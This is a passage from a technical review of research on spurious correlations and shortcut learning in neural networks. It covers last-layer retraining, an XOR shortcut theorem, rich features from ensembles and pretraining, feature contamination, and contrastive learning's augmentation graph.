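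Tests supported neither part of the explanation. Hill and colleagues measured collapse by comparing the spread of features within classes with the spread between class averages. This measure would approach zero in a full collapse, but it didn't on any of four datasets, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. The new heads were also still far from the maximum-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps. A group's smallest margin didn't predict its test accuracy well either. The correlations ranged from 0.27 to 0.29 on Waterbirds, 0.46 to 0.53 on CelebA, 0.21 to 0.50 on MultiNLI, and −0.14 to 0.06 on CivilComments.

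Hill and colleagues then varied the size of the rare groups relative to the common ones from 5% to 100%, separately for the original training set and for the held-out set used to train the new head, while keeping the amount of data fixed. Retraining the head clearly helped only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it did harm when the held-out set was less balanced. Worst-group accuracy with a new head was similar to that of a whole network trained at the same balance. The correlation between the two kinds of model, averaged over the ratios, was 0.93 on Waterbirds, 0.74 on CelebA, 0.80 on MultiNLI and nearly 1 on CivilComments. Each average covers only five ratios, and at one of them the correlation on CelebA was 0.35.

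The earlier gains on Waterbirds came from using held-out images that LaBonte and colleagues had taken from the validation set, in which half the landbirds and half the waterbirds are on each background. For CelebA and CivilComments, they had started from networks that a poor class-balancing method had made worse, which left more room for improvement. Without any class balancing, retraining on equally unbalanced data either lowered worst-group accuracy or made no clear difference.

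Automatic feature reweighting balances the groups indirectly, although it too seems to work without balanced data. The method weights each held-out example in proportion to $e^{-\gamma p}$, where $p$ is the probability that the original network gives to the correct label and the user sets $\gamma$. With $\gamma=4$, an example with $p=0.1$ counts about 25 times as much as one with $p=0.9$. The original network does worst on the rare groups, so their examples get more weight without anyone having to label the groups.

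These findings are consistent with the hypothesis about features. If a new head on biased features does about as well as a whole network trained on balanced data, the features can't be limiting performance much. But Hill and colleagues note that there is still no substantial theory of why ERM learns the core features.

Training the new head also requires examples that break the correlation, and these may not exist. In one of the datasets that Izmailov and colleagues used, the task is to detect a collapsed lung from chest X-rays. Many of the sick patients already have a chest drain, a treatment for the condition, but no healthy patient has one, so it is impossible to build a balanced set. A new head raised the worst-group AUC, the probability of ranking a sick patient above a healthy one, only from 68.8% to 71.6%.

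## When does a spurious feature stop the right features from being learned?

Last-layer retraining works only if the feature extractor has already learned the core feature. It failed on vehicle images when the spurious feature was perfectly correlated with the label, so models trained with ERM don't always learn the core feature. Several theories and experiments address when a spurious feature prevents this learning.

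### Using a spurious feature without needing it

In the cat-and-dog example, the setting added information because the network misjudged 15% of the shapes. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) shows that ERM can use a spurious feature even when a linear classifier could get every label right from the core features alone.

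One reason concerns the maximum-margin classifier, the one with the smallest weights that gets every training example right by a margin of at least 1. Larger training sets require larger weights, probably because they contain more hard cases. Let $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$ be the size of the weights needed to classify all the photos by shape, and $\|w_{\min}\|$ the smaller size needed for only the photos that break the correlation. The classifier can save weight by using the setting for most photos and shape mainly for the exceptions. If the setting takes the values 1 and −1, its weight is at least

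$$1-2\sqrt{\|w_{\min}\|/\|w_{\text{all}}\|}.$$

For a ratio of 0.04, this is 0.6. Reversing the setting then lowers a photo's margin by at least 1.2, so the classifier misclassifies photos that had a margin of 1.

Gradient descent can cause the same problem even when the maximum-margin classifier ignores the setting. At the start of training, all examples affect the gradient about equally, so the first steps give weight to the setting if most photos follow the correlation. Later steps correct this slowly because the gradients shrink as the fit improves. The setting's influence relative to shape falls in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the training time, so halving it requires squaring the training time. To test this in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues duplicated the images that followed a correlation until they outnumbered the others ten to one. The networks relied more on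 the spurious feature, even though the set of distinct images was unchanged.

These classifiers still use the core feature. But if that feature is harder to learn than the spurious one, a network may hardly learn it.

### An XOR label with a simple shortcut

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove this for inputs made of $d$ numbers, each 1 or −1. The label is the XOR of the first two, $y=-x_1x_2$, which is 1 if they differ and −1 if they are equal. Neither number predicts the label by itself. The spurious feature is the third number, $x_3$, which equals the label except in a share $\lambda$ of cases, called *counterexamples*. The remaining numbers are random.

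The network has two layers and computes

$$f(x)=\frac1p\sum_{j=1}^{p}a_j\max(0,\,w_j^\top x).$$

Both layers train together by stochastic gradient descent on the logistic loss, with new examples at every step.

Training begins with a very short phase in which each neuron's weight on $x_3$ takes the same sign as its output weight $a_j$. The two weights then reinforce each other, and the weight on $x_3$ grows exponentially. The XOR weights also grow exponentially in this second phase, but from a starting point about $\sqrt d$ times smaller. By the end of this phase, the network's prediction equals $x_3$ on nearly all inputs. In the third phase, which takes up most of training, the weight on $x_3$ grows more slowly and the XOR weights hardly grow at all.

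The theorem assumes that $\lambda$ shrinks faster than $1/\log d$ as $d$ increases, and that the learning rate $\eta$, the batch size, the number of neurons and the size of the initial weights lie in suitable ranges. For a large enough constant $C$, after about $\log(d)/\eta$ steps,

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{majority}}\ge 1-d^{-C}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{minority}}\le d^{-C}$$

with probability at least $1-d^{-C}$. The minority consists of the counterexamples, so as $d$ grows the network gets almost all of them wrong, which is worse than guessing. Without the correlation, about the same number of steps would be enough to learn XOR. The theorem doesn't show that the network would never learn XOR with longer training.

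### Why the core feature stops growing

How much an example changes the weights depends on its margin $\gamma=y f(x)$, which is positive if the network classifies the example correctly. Under the logistic loss, the example's gradient is proportional to $1/(1+e^{\gamma})$, the probability that the network assigns to the wrong label. This factor is 0.5 at the start of training and 0.007 at a margin of 5.

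Once the network relies on $x_3$, the majority examples have a margin of about $\gamma$ and the counterexamples about $-\gamma$. The average factor is then

$$\frac{1-\lambda}{1+e^{\gamma}}+\frac{\lambda}{1+e^{-\gamma}}.$$

With $\gamma=5$ and $\lambda=0.1\%$, it is 0.0077, about 65 times smaller than at the start. The network could still learn XOR from the majority examples, but they contribute almost no gradient because the shortcut already classifies them correctly. The counterexamples contribute nearly their full gradient, but there are too few of them. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes the same mechanism in a network separating two classes of points in a plane. When a small shift of the points made one axis enough to separate the classes, the network used only that axis.

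### What changes with a fixed share of counterexamples

If $\lambda$ stays constant, the counterexamples eventually stop the shortcut's weight from growing. The weight settles where the network's confidence equals the share of cases in which the shortcut is right, at a margin of $\gamma^*=\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$. For $\lambda=10\%$, this margin is 2.20, the same as the weight on the setting in the cat-and-dog example.

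At that point the average factor is $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$, compared with 0.5 without the correlation, so the gradient for the core feature is $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$ times its normal size. This factor is small when the correlation is strong, but it isn't zero, so the core feature keeps growing. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) had already derived this factor for a wider family of features.

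LaBonte and Muthukumar calculate how fast for an idealized single neuron. Its XOR weight grows at the rate

$$R(\lambda)=2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

and overtakes the weight on the shortcut after a time of about $\ln(\sqrt{\gamma^*}/w_0)/R(\lambda)$, where $w_0$ is the initial XOR weight and time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The table uses $w_0=0.001$.

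| Share of counterexamples | Core gradient relative to no correlation | Growth rate $R$ | Time until XOR overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.014 | 571 |
| 1% | 4% | 0.091 | 84 |
| 10% | 36% | 0.40 | 18 |

The evidence for whole networks comes from simulations. With $d=100$, ten neurons and a large enough $\lambda$, several neurons began to learn XOR around step 500. In similar runs with 50 neurons, the network eventually classified both groups perfectly. Some neurons responded mainly to XOR and others mainly to $x_3$, and the $x_3$ neurons never disappeared. This split would explain why last-layer retraining can work, because a new head can give more weight to the XOR neurons. There is still no proof for the full network with constant $\lambda$.

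### Adding counterexamples

In the idealized model, adding counterexamples helps most when there are very few. Doubling their share from 0.1% to 0.2% raises the growth rate by 80%, while doubling it from 10% to 20% raises the rate by 12%. The formula isn't a good guide to weaker correlations, because the model ties the neuron's output weight to the strength of the shortcut. This makes the growth rate it predicts fall once the share of counterexamples passes about 18%.

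More data can do harm if it follows the same correlation. Suppose 100 of 10,000 training photos are counterexamples, and we add 90,000 photos that all agree with the shortcut. The share of counterexamples falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the core feature needs about seven times as many steps to overtake the shortcut. In the coverage account, the added photos would do no harm because the number of counterexamples hasn't changed. Discarding majority examples has the opposite effect, and LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest that this may be why it often improves accuracy on the minority.

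*Stable but Wrong* (2026) tests what kind of additional data helps. Networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, had learned to rely on a small patch as a marker for automobiles. Adding the patch to images of other things changed 33.5% of their answers, compared with 1.2% for networks trained on clean data. Updating the networks with relevant counterexamples reduced this to about 10% and raised accuracy on automobiles from 48.3% to 80.5%. Matched examples without the patch reduced the share of changed answers only to about 25%. Variety therefore seems to help mainly when it breaks the correlation that the network relies on.

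The share of counterexamples required also depends on the shortcut. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) varied this share in training sets of 4,000 or 5,000 questions. When a shortcut was easier to learn, models needed a smaller share of counterexamples to do equally well on questions where the shortcut worked and questions where it didn't.

### Relative complexity

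That result is somewhat surprising, since Qiu and colleagues find that simpler spurious features delay learning of the core feature more. However, the two studies measure different things, and a model can be equally accurate on two kinds of question without having learned the core feature quickly.

Qiu and colleagues use *parities*, which are products of several inputs that are each 1 or −1. XOR is a parity of two inputs, up to its sign, and parities of more inputs are harder to learn. In their theory, the initial gradient shrinks by a factor of about $\sqrt n$ for each additional input, where $n$ is the total number of inputs. With 100 inputs, the initial gradient for a strongly correlated spurious parity of two is therefore roughly 100 times as large as that for a core parity of four.

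In their experiments, strengthening the spurious feature's correlation with the label made little difference up to a threshold, beyond which the time needed to learn the core feature rose sharply. Even a spurious feature almost as complex as the core feature caused some delay. This delay lowered accuracy when data was limited, but with unlimited new data, networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly even when the spurious feature matched the label 99% of the time.

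A network doesn't always learn the spurious feature first. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that it does in a simplified model, but Qiu and colleagues found that networks learned the spurious and right features at the same time when the features were *staircase* functions, whose simpler parts help with learning the harder ones. This is a problem for methods that identify counterexamples by the mistakes a network makes early in training.

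The training procedure also matters. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) find that high learning rates make networks use core features more. They link this to confident mistakes on counterexamples to the spurious correlation, which produce the largest gradients under the logistic loss.

### Relative noise

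In the XOR model the core feature always gives the right label. Real labels contain errors, and a spurious feature may predict them better than the core feature does. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, analyse this case for a two-layer linear network. The label is a function of the core features plus noise with variance $\eta_{\text{core}}^2$. In training, the spurious features are a copy of the label plus noise with variance $\eta_{\text{spu}}^2$, and in testing only the noise remains. The best fit to the training data gives the core features a fraction

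$$\alpha=\frac{\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}{\eta_{\text{core}}^2+\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}$$

of the total weight.

If the spurious noise has three times the standard deviation of the core noise, $\alpha$ is 0.9, and after long training a new head fitted on test data has an error at most 11% above the lowest possible. If the core noise has the larger standard deviation by the same factor, $\alpha$ is 0.1, and Ye and colleagues prove that the error can be far above the lowest possible. The extractor's few outputs mix the two kinds of feature, so a head that amplifies the weak core part also amplifies the spurious noise.

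They tested this by flipping labels and comparing new heads on ImageNet features before and after those features were trained on the task. On images that combined a CIFAR-10 object with a handwritten digit, task training improved accuracy by 6.7 points when core noise was lower than spurious noise. As core noise rose relative to spurious noise, this gain became a loss of up to 12 points. On Waterbirds, where spurious noise was 5%, task training raised worst-group accuracy by 1.81 points with clean labels but lowered it by 5.5 points with 10% core noise. It was already harmful at 6% core noise, close to the predicted crossover. CelebA fits the prediction less well, since training still gave a gain of 0.5 points with 10% core noise and only 6% spurious noise.

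Low noise in the core feature doesn't guarantee that a network will learn it. The XOR label has no noise, yet the network fails to learn it in the time the theorem covers. Ye and colleagues' linear model leaves out differences in complexity. It also assumes unlimited data, and its main guarantee assumes long training.

### What a perfect correlation removes

Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, shows that a network can learn one part of a core feature but not another. The training images combined a handwritten digit with a CIFAR-10 image of an automobile, a truck, a cat or a dog. One digit appeared only with automobiles and cats, and the other only with trucks and dogs. The network therefore had to learn to tell cats from automobiles, but it could use the digit to tell cats from dogs.

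The test paired digits and images freely. The table compares the network before last-layer retraining, the same network after it, and a network trained on the CIFAR-10 images.

| Network | Correct class | Correct as animal or vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with digits | 49.24% | 96.83% |
| Trained with digits, new head | 68.12% | 97.55% |
| Trained on CIFAR-10 images | 87.75% | 98.30% |

When the network with the new head correctly identified an image as an animal or a vehicle, it chose the right one of the two classes in that category about 70% of the time, compared with 89% for the network trained without digits and 50% for guessing. So the features retained only some of the information that the digit had made unnecessary. Some of what they retained may be a by-product of learning to tell animals from vehicles.

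### Where the loss occurs

In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) looked for the layers responsible for shortcuts. They divided each of four pretrained image networks into six blocks, with the head as the last block. They trained some blocks on biased data and others on clean data, in which the spurious feature didn't predict the label, and measured errors on clean test images.

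When the correlation was very strong, training only the head on clean data removed between 67% and 88% of the extra error the bias caused. The rest came from core information missing from the features, mostly because of the last block before the head. For example, VGG-11 had an error of 7.2% on CIFAR-10 after training on clean data and 52.4% after training with digits as watermarks. With only the head trained on clean data, its error would be about 18%.

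The reverse experiment shows that the problem originates in the blocks before the head. When the features came from clean training, fitting the head to biased data added almost no error on CIFAR-10 or Waterbirds, and accounted for at most 17.5% of the total increase in error on CelebA. The spurious information enters at different depths depending on the dataset and the network. Watermark information enters relatively early, while on CelebA most of the effect appears just before the head.

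### When core features survive

A network trained with ERM is likely to learn the core feature if a fixed share of the examples break the correlation between the spurious feature and the label, and if it trains on enough data for long enough. The few thousand images in Waterbirds weren't enough for a network trained from scratch. The core feature should also be less noisy than the spurious one and not much harder to learn. If the correlation is perfect, a network will probably learn only the parts of the core feature that it needs in addition to the spurious one, unless it already has the other parts from pretraining or learns them as a by-product.

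## Do richer features explain why broad pretraining helps?

Training can neglect a useful feature because the feature duplicates what the network has already learned, even when there is no spurious feature. The neglected feature may be the one that still works after a distribution shift. According to the rich-feature account, broad data make more features useful during training, so a network pretrained on such data keeps more of them.

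### Features that are redundant until the data change

Suppose a network trains on daytime photos in which either the ears or the snout is enough to identify the animal. Once the network recognizes ears, learning to recognize snouts can't lower its training loss any further. But in night photos, dark ears may be invisible against the sky while the flash still lights up the snout, and a network that learned only ears then can't identify the animal.

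Zhang and Bottou (2023), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, make this precise. Let $C_P^*(\Phi)$ be the lowest loss that a linear head can reach on distribution $P$ with the set of features $\Phi$. One set $\Phi_1$ contains information that another set $\Phi_2$ lacks if adding it helps:

$$C_P^*(\Phi_1\cup\Phi_2)<C_P^*(\Phi_2).$$

If two training runs both reach the lowest loss on $P$ that any features allow, neither run's features add predictive information to the other's on $P$, because combining them cannot lower the loss further. The two sets may still differ in usefulness on other distributions. For example, one run may have kept the ears and the other the snout, and the two sets are then no longer equivalent on night photos.

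Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, seems to remove redundant features. When Zhang and Bottou trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, weight decay raised its accuracy from 91.4% to 94.9% but lowered the accuracy of a linear probe of the same features on CIFAR-100 from 49.7% to 29.2%. When features trained on CIFAR-100 were probed on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by only three points. Yunis (2026) finds in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* that weight decay lowers the effective rank of weight matrices, roughly the number of independent directions they use, which would fit this explanation.

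### Several networks against one

Zhang and Bottou tested whether a single run leaves out useful features by training the same ResNet-50 several times on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They joined the networks' features into one vector and trained a linear head on it for each new task. One of these tasks was iNaturalist, which consists of photos of plant and animal species.

| Network | Parameters | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
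|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 75.58% | 37.91% | 73.23% | 90.57% |
| One ResNet-50, four times as wide | 375 million | 78.46% | 38.71% | 74.81% | 92.13% |
| Four ResNet-50s, trained as one network | 94 million | 75.62% | 41.89% | 74.06% | 90.61% |
| Four ResNet-50s, trained separately | 94 million | 78.15% | 46.55% | 78.19% | 93.09% |
| Ten ResNet-50s, trained separately | 235 million | 78.36% | 49.65% | 79.61% | 93.75% |

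The ten separate networks and the wide network have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, but the ten score 11 points higher on iNaturalist and have fewer parameters. Training four networks as one loses more than half of the gain from training them separately. One of the four then contributes nearly all of the performance, and the ImageNet accuracies of the parts differ by as much as 73 points.

A single training run finds some of the missing features but doesn't keep them. On tasks with one or five labelled examples per class, joining five snapshots from one run at a high learning rate worked about as well as joining five separately trained networks. Fine-tuning can lose features too. Zhang and Bottou got poor results when they fine-tuned the joined networks all at once, but fine-tuning each network separately and then fitting one head preserved the advantage of joining them.

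The effect persists with broad data. Joining networks pretrained on a billion Instagram images also improved linear probing, although those networks differed in size as well as in seed. Yunis likewise finds that networks differing only in seed together do much better in linear probing on other datasets than one network with more parameters. For images, making the networks differ in which examples they represent as similar improved results substantially further. In language modelling, none of the methods for increasing diversity clearly beat networks that differed only in seed.

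Most of these tests gave the new head labelled examples of a new task, whereas a distribution shift usually comes without labels. Camelyon17 is closer to that situation, because models learn to detect tumours in tissue images from three hospitals and are tested on images from another. In Zhang and Bottou's experiments, single networks averaged 66.6% on the new hospital, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points between runs. Joining 20 networks raised the average to 76.5% and cut the deviation to 0.5 points. Some of that gain may come from averaging out the differences between runs, as in any ensemble, rather than from features that a single run lacked.

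### Penalties need features to work on

Many training methods for distribution shift use data from several environments and penalize features whose relation to the label varies between them. A standard test is ColoredMNIST, in which handwritten digits are labelled by whether they are below 5, and 25% of the labels are wrong. The digit's colour agrees with the label in 80% of one training set, 90% of another and 10% of the test set.

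A widely used penalty, IRMv1, changes the training objective to

$$\sum_e L_e(f)+\lambda\sum_e\left(\frac{d}{dw}L_e(w f)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2,$$

where $L_e$ is the loss in environment $e$. The penalty is zero if slightly scaling the network's outputs up or down wouldn't lower the loss in any environment. A network that uses only colour should output a margin of $\ln(0.8/0.2)=1.39$ in the first training set and $\ln(0.9/0.1)=2.20$ in the second, so no single scale suits both. For the digit's shape, the best margin is $\ln(0.75/0.25)=1.10$ in both.

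However, a network that outputs 0 for every image also avoids the penalty, because scaling 0 changes nothing. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2023) proves that a network trained from small random weights with a heavy penalty can therefore satisfy the penalty while learning almost nothing of either feature. If the network has already learned both features through ERM, the next step with the penalty strengthens the core feature and weakens the spurious one. But if it has hardly learned the core feature through ERM, that step weakens the core feature further.

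The proofs cover only IRMv1 in a two-layer network, and the results on training after ERM also assume linear units and cover only a single step. Whether another penalty could create missing features therefore remains open. However, experiments suggest that the problem is common. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, tried nine methods for distribution shift on ColoredMNIST, each with five penalty strengths, and all nine failed when training started from random weights. Training with ERM first helped, but too much of it could lower accuracy by more than 20 points.

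### Searching for neglected features

Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou therefore build a varied set of features first, with a procedure they call Bonsai:

1. Train a network with ERM and divide the training examples into those it classifies correctly and those it gets wrong.
2. Train a second network from scratch to minimize the higher of the average losses on these two groups. The first network's features do badly on the second group, so the new network has to find others.
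3. Train one more network to reproduce the answers of both, with a separate head for each, so that its feature extractor has to contain what both need.

On ColoredMNIST, six penalty methods scored 44% to 54% when trained from random weights, and 68% to 70% with fixed Bonsai features. The settings were chosen on the test set, which inflates all the methods' scores. An ordinary ERM head on the same Bonsai features scored only 35.6%, because colour is still the better predictor in training.

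On Camelyon17, an ERM head on fixed Bonsai features reached 78.2% accuracy, compared with 66.6% for ordinary ERM. A third round of feature search lowered accuracy to 72.9%. The third network found features that were less predictive, and the final network had to fit them into the same space as the others.

A test by Chen and colleagues suggests that ERM's features are rich enough on Camelyon17, contrary to what Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou conclude. They fitted new heads on a random split of the data that included the test hospital, and ERM features reached 95.1%, against 95.2% for Bonsai features. So ERM had learned nearly everything a head needed for the new hospital, and Bonsai probably did better because it made the right features easier to pick using the training hospitals alone. Chen and colleagues also propose FeAT, a method that searches for new features while retaining the old ones.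 On four other real datasets, it improved the results of new heads by at most 1.6 points over ERM.

### Does broader data give richer features?

Joining networks and searching for neglected features both leave the training data unchanged, so they test whether richer features help but not whether broad data produce them.

In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) looked at where in a network useful features disappear. They trained 64 image networks and fitted linear heads to every layer's features, for both the original task and other datasets. In many networks, accuracy on the other datasets peaked at a middle layer and then fell, while accuracy on the original task kept rising. The later layers had compressed away information that the original task didn't need.

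Dividing a fixed training set of 10,000 images into more classes, up to 100, greatly reduced this loss. Adding more images per class had much less effect. The benefit of more classes agrees with the square-root rule of the task-diversity account, which, fitted to 50,000 images, would put the best number of classes for 10,000 images between about 60 and 130. Random cropping and flipping of the training images raised the share of peak accuracy that the last layer retained from 64% to 78%, and higher resolution also helped. Greater depth lowered the share, from 89% for an 11-layer network to 69% for a 17-layer one. A higher number of parameters per training image was also associated with a lower share.

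These results support the idea that variety makes a network keep features it would otherwise discard, but they don't distinguish the rich-feature account from the task-diversity account, which also predicts that more classes will help. They also involve new tasks with new labels, as most of Zhang and Bottou's tests do.

### How captions could add features

Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) prove in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* that two mechanisms can favour core features in image-caption training. Their theory uses linear encoders and a simplified contrastive loss.

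The first mechanism is called *intra-class contrasting*. Suppose most cows in the training photos stand on grass. Grass looks much the same everywhere, while cows vary in shape and colour, so grass is the more reliable cue for an ordinary classifier. But the contrastive loss also pushes each cow photo away from the captions of other cow photos. The cows' appearance helps tell these photos apart, provided that the captions describe it, but the grass doesn't.

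In the model, the core feature $z_{\text{core}}$ averages 1 for cows and −1 for the other class, with variance $\sigma^2$. The grass feature $z_{\text{grass}}$ stays close to 1 or −1 and agrees with the label with probability $p$. After training, an image's similarity to the prompt "cow" is approximately

$$(1+\sigma^2)\,z_{\text{core}}+(2p-1)\,z_{\text{grass}}.$$

With $\sigma^2=1$ and $p=0.95$, a typical cow on a beach scores $2-0.9=1.1$, so the answer is "cow". The best classifier for the training distribution instead adds log-odds of 2 for the cow's appearance and $-\ln 19=-2.94$ for the missing grass, which gives $-0.94$ and the wrong answer. When the correlation is nearly perfect, supervised learning has an accuracy of at most one third on images that break it, by the theorem, while contrastive training reaches 69%.

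The second mechanism is *inter-class feature sharing*. Photos labelled "tree" may all show green leaves, while bare trees appear only in the background of photos labelled "wolf" or "ski resort". Those labels don't mention the trees, so a classifier trained on them doesn't learn that the bare trees are trees. If captions do mention them, a model trained contrastively on the captions can learn that trees and green leaves are separate things.

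The theorem's guarantee for contrastive training requires many classes. Suppose a spurious feature is ten times as strong as the core feature, and background features have a third of their usual strength. Supervised learning then reaches at most 60% accuracy after the shift, and the theorem guarantees 100% for contrastive training only with more than about 3,600 classes. If the spurious feature is only twice as strong as the core feature, about 130 classes are enough. With twice the minimum number of classes, the captions need to mention only about half of the background features. If the captions contain only the class label, contrastive training loses its advantage.

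Xue and colleagues tested the first mechanism on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds, using simulated captions. Contrastive training was more robust than supervised learning only when the captions specified which digit was shown and not just its class. Details about the background's shade made almost no difference. On real photos, robustness fell when they stopped the loss from contrasting images and captions of the same class, or when they replaced captions with labels. For the comparison with labels, they trained only a small network on top of frozen pretrained encoders, so that result is weak evidence about pretraining itself.

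The theory also conflicts somewhat with Fang and colleagues' finding that adding captions to ImageNet images didn't improve robustness, although those captions were Flickr titles and tags, which may rarely describe what an animal looks like. But rich captions can't be the main reason for CLIP's robustness, since training on varied images with almost no language gave similar robustness.

### Many concepts without robustness

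Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues measured richness more directly in *Interpreting CLIP* (2023). They used images labelled with 1,197 concepts, such as "street", "flower" and "swirly". They counted a concept as encoded if some direction in a network's features separated images with the concept from images without it. They examined only the directions that the network's head uses.

Robust CLIP models encoded many more concepts than ordinary ImageNet classifiers, as the rich-feature account predicts. But the CLIP models that Fang and colleagues had trained on captioned ImageNet images aren't robust, and two of them also encoded many more concepts. One of these had learned from the images' titles, and the other from titles and descriptions. A third model, trained on the same images with captions that also included tags, encoded barely more concepts than an ordinary classifier. The number of concepts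 therefore seems to depend mostly on the text, and robustness on the images.

The presence of a few features with activations far above the average tracked robustness more closely. Crabbé and colleagues found these outliers in many robust models but in none of the models that weren't robust. They suggest that large and diverse training data cause both the outliers and the robustness, so the outliers may not be what makes the models robust.

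### Features that have nothing to do with the label

If a network can encode many concepts and still fail, the way it combines them may matter more than their number. In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) first took pretrained models such as CLIP and trained new networks of the same design, from random weights, to reproduce the pretrained features on a task's training images. They then fitted a linear head to each.

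The copies did about as well as the originals on in-distribution data, but on shifted versions of ImageNet they closed only about half the gap in effective robustness between ordinary networks and the originals. They did even worse on wildlife photos and on DomainNet, which includes sketches and paintings. Matching the originals' rich features on narrow data wasn't enough to reproduce their robustness.

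One simple explanation is coverage. Two networks can agree on every training image and still differ on sketches, so training on sketches as well could help. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues reject the related idea that CLIP is robust because it has seen such images before. They cite the finding that CLIP stays robust when close matches to the test images are removed from its training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues have since weakened that argument by showing that CLIP's accuracy on renditions depends heavily on the other drawings and paintings in its training data.

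Their own explanation is *feature contamination*: networks learn features that have no correlation with the label, and these features then interfere with the core ones. Take brightness, which averages 0.5 in photos of both cats and dogs. A ReLU neuron that helps to recognize cats soon becomes active for most cats and few dogs, say 90% and 10%. An example changes the neuron's weights only if the neuron is active. Cat photos push its weight on brightness up and dog photos push it down, so the net push is proportional to

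$$\tfrac12(0.9-0.1)\times0.5=0.2.$$

A linear neuron responds to every photo, so the two pushes cancel and it learns nothing about brightness.

The harm comes when brightness changes. Suppose a cat's shape contributes 1 to the neuron's input and daytime brightness contributes another 1. If brightness contributes −1 at night, the total is 0 and the neuron no longer responds to the cat. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network can reach almost zero training loss and still have a substantial loss after such a shift, even though the core features determine the label perfectly and training includes weight decay. The same network with linear units hardly learns the background features. In the theorem, the background features are never negative in training and never positive in the test, so the shift takes them outside the support of the training distribution.

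The evidence for deep networks is only suggestive. Their neurons come to respond to only a few classes and become less selective on shifted data. A ResNet trained on images with red borders unrelated to the label also showed clear traces of colour in its features.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues conjecture that diverse pretraining *linearizes* the uncorrelated features rather than removing them. Brightness and shape would then lie along separate directions, so a head could use shape and ignore brightness. On this view, the problem is how features are arranged rather than a lack of them. The paper offers preliminary experiments in support and leaves the proof to future work. The concept counts don't settle whether pretraining separates features, because a network can encode a concept without keeping it separate from others. In the CLIP models, a single direction encoded between 3 and 16 concepts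 on average.

### Is richness necessary or sufficient?

Rich features are most useful when nobody knows in advance which features will still predict the label after the shift. When someone does know, a large stock of features isn't necessary for robustness. On ColoredMNIST, a network trained on images without colour scored 72.1%, better than any method with Bonsai features, but removing colour required knowing that it was the wrong feature. A method that guesses, by looking for the second-easiest feature, scored 70.9% on ColoredMNIST but only 51.0% on a version where shape was the better predictor in training. The six penalty methods with Bonsai features scored between 72% and 84% on that version.

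Richer features aren't sufficient either, as the ERM head on Bonsai features and the CLIP models trained on captioned ImageNet images show. The head must also give the right features enough weight, and narrow training data may not reveal which those are. Richer features therefore better explain why broad pretraining helps with new tasks, where new labels can guide the head, than why it helps when the task stays the same and the inputs change.

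## How does contrastive pretraining connect domains that look different?

When the task stays the same but the inputs change, a head fitted to one kind of image has to work on another. For example, we may want to classify photos of clocks and butterflies when we only have labels for sketches of them. A head trained on the sketches will work on the photos if the same direction in feature space separates clocks from butterflies in both. Contrastive pretraining on unlabelled sketches and photos can arrange the features this way.

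### A graph of altered images

SimCLR and similar methods train a network to produce similar features for altered copies of one image and dissimilar features for different images. The alterations, called *augmentations*, include cropping, blurring and changing colours.

HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, describe this process with an *augmentation graph*. Each node is an altered image. The edge between two nodes $x$ and $x'$ has the weight

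$$w(x,x')=\mathbb{E}_{\bar x}\big[\mathcal{A}(x\mid\bar x)\,\mathcal{A}(x'\mid\bar x)\big],$$

where $\bar x$ is a random original and $\mathcal{A}(x\mid\bar x)$ is the probability that altering it produces $x$. The weight is therefore the probability of getting $x$ and $x'$ as two copies of one original. It is practically zero for a crop of a cat and a crop of a dog. But two French bulldogs that look very different may be connected by a chain of other bulldogs, each similar to the next.

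The graph contains every image that the data source could produce. A graph of the training images alone would have almost no edges, because two training images rarely share an altered copy. The theory therefore relies on the network to generalize from the training images to the full graph.

HaoChen and colleagues use a contrastive loss that is easier to analyse than SimCLR's and works about as well in practice:

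$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x)^\top\phi(x^+)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(\phi(x)^\top\phi(x'))^2\big].$$

Here $x$ and $x^+$ are copies of one image, and $x$ and $x'$ are copies of two random images. Apart from a constant, this *spectral loss* equals the squared difference between the matrix of rescaled edge weights and the matrix of the features' inner products, scaled to match. With $k$ features, the matrix of inner products has rank at most $k$. The best approximation of that rank keeps the graph's $k$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, so these eigenvectors determine the features.

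The 2021 paper proves that a linear head on such features has low error if the graph has few edges between classes and its clusters are well connected internally. The theorem assumes that the labelled examples come from the same distribution as the test data, so it doesn't cover a head trained on one cluster of clocks and tested on another.

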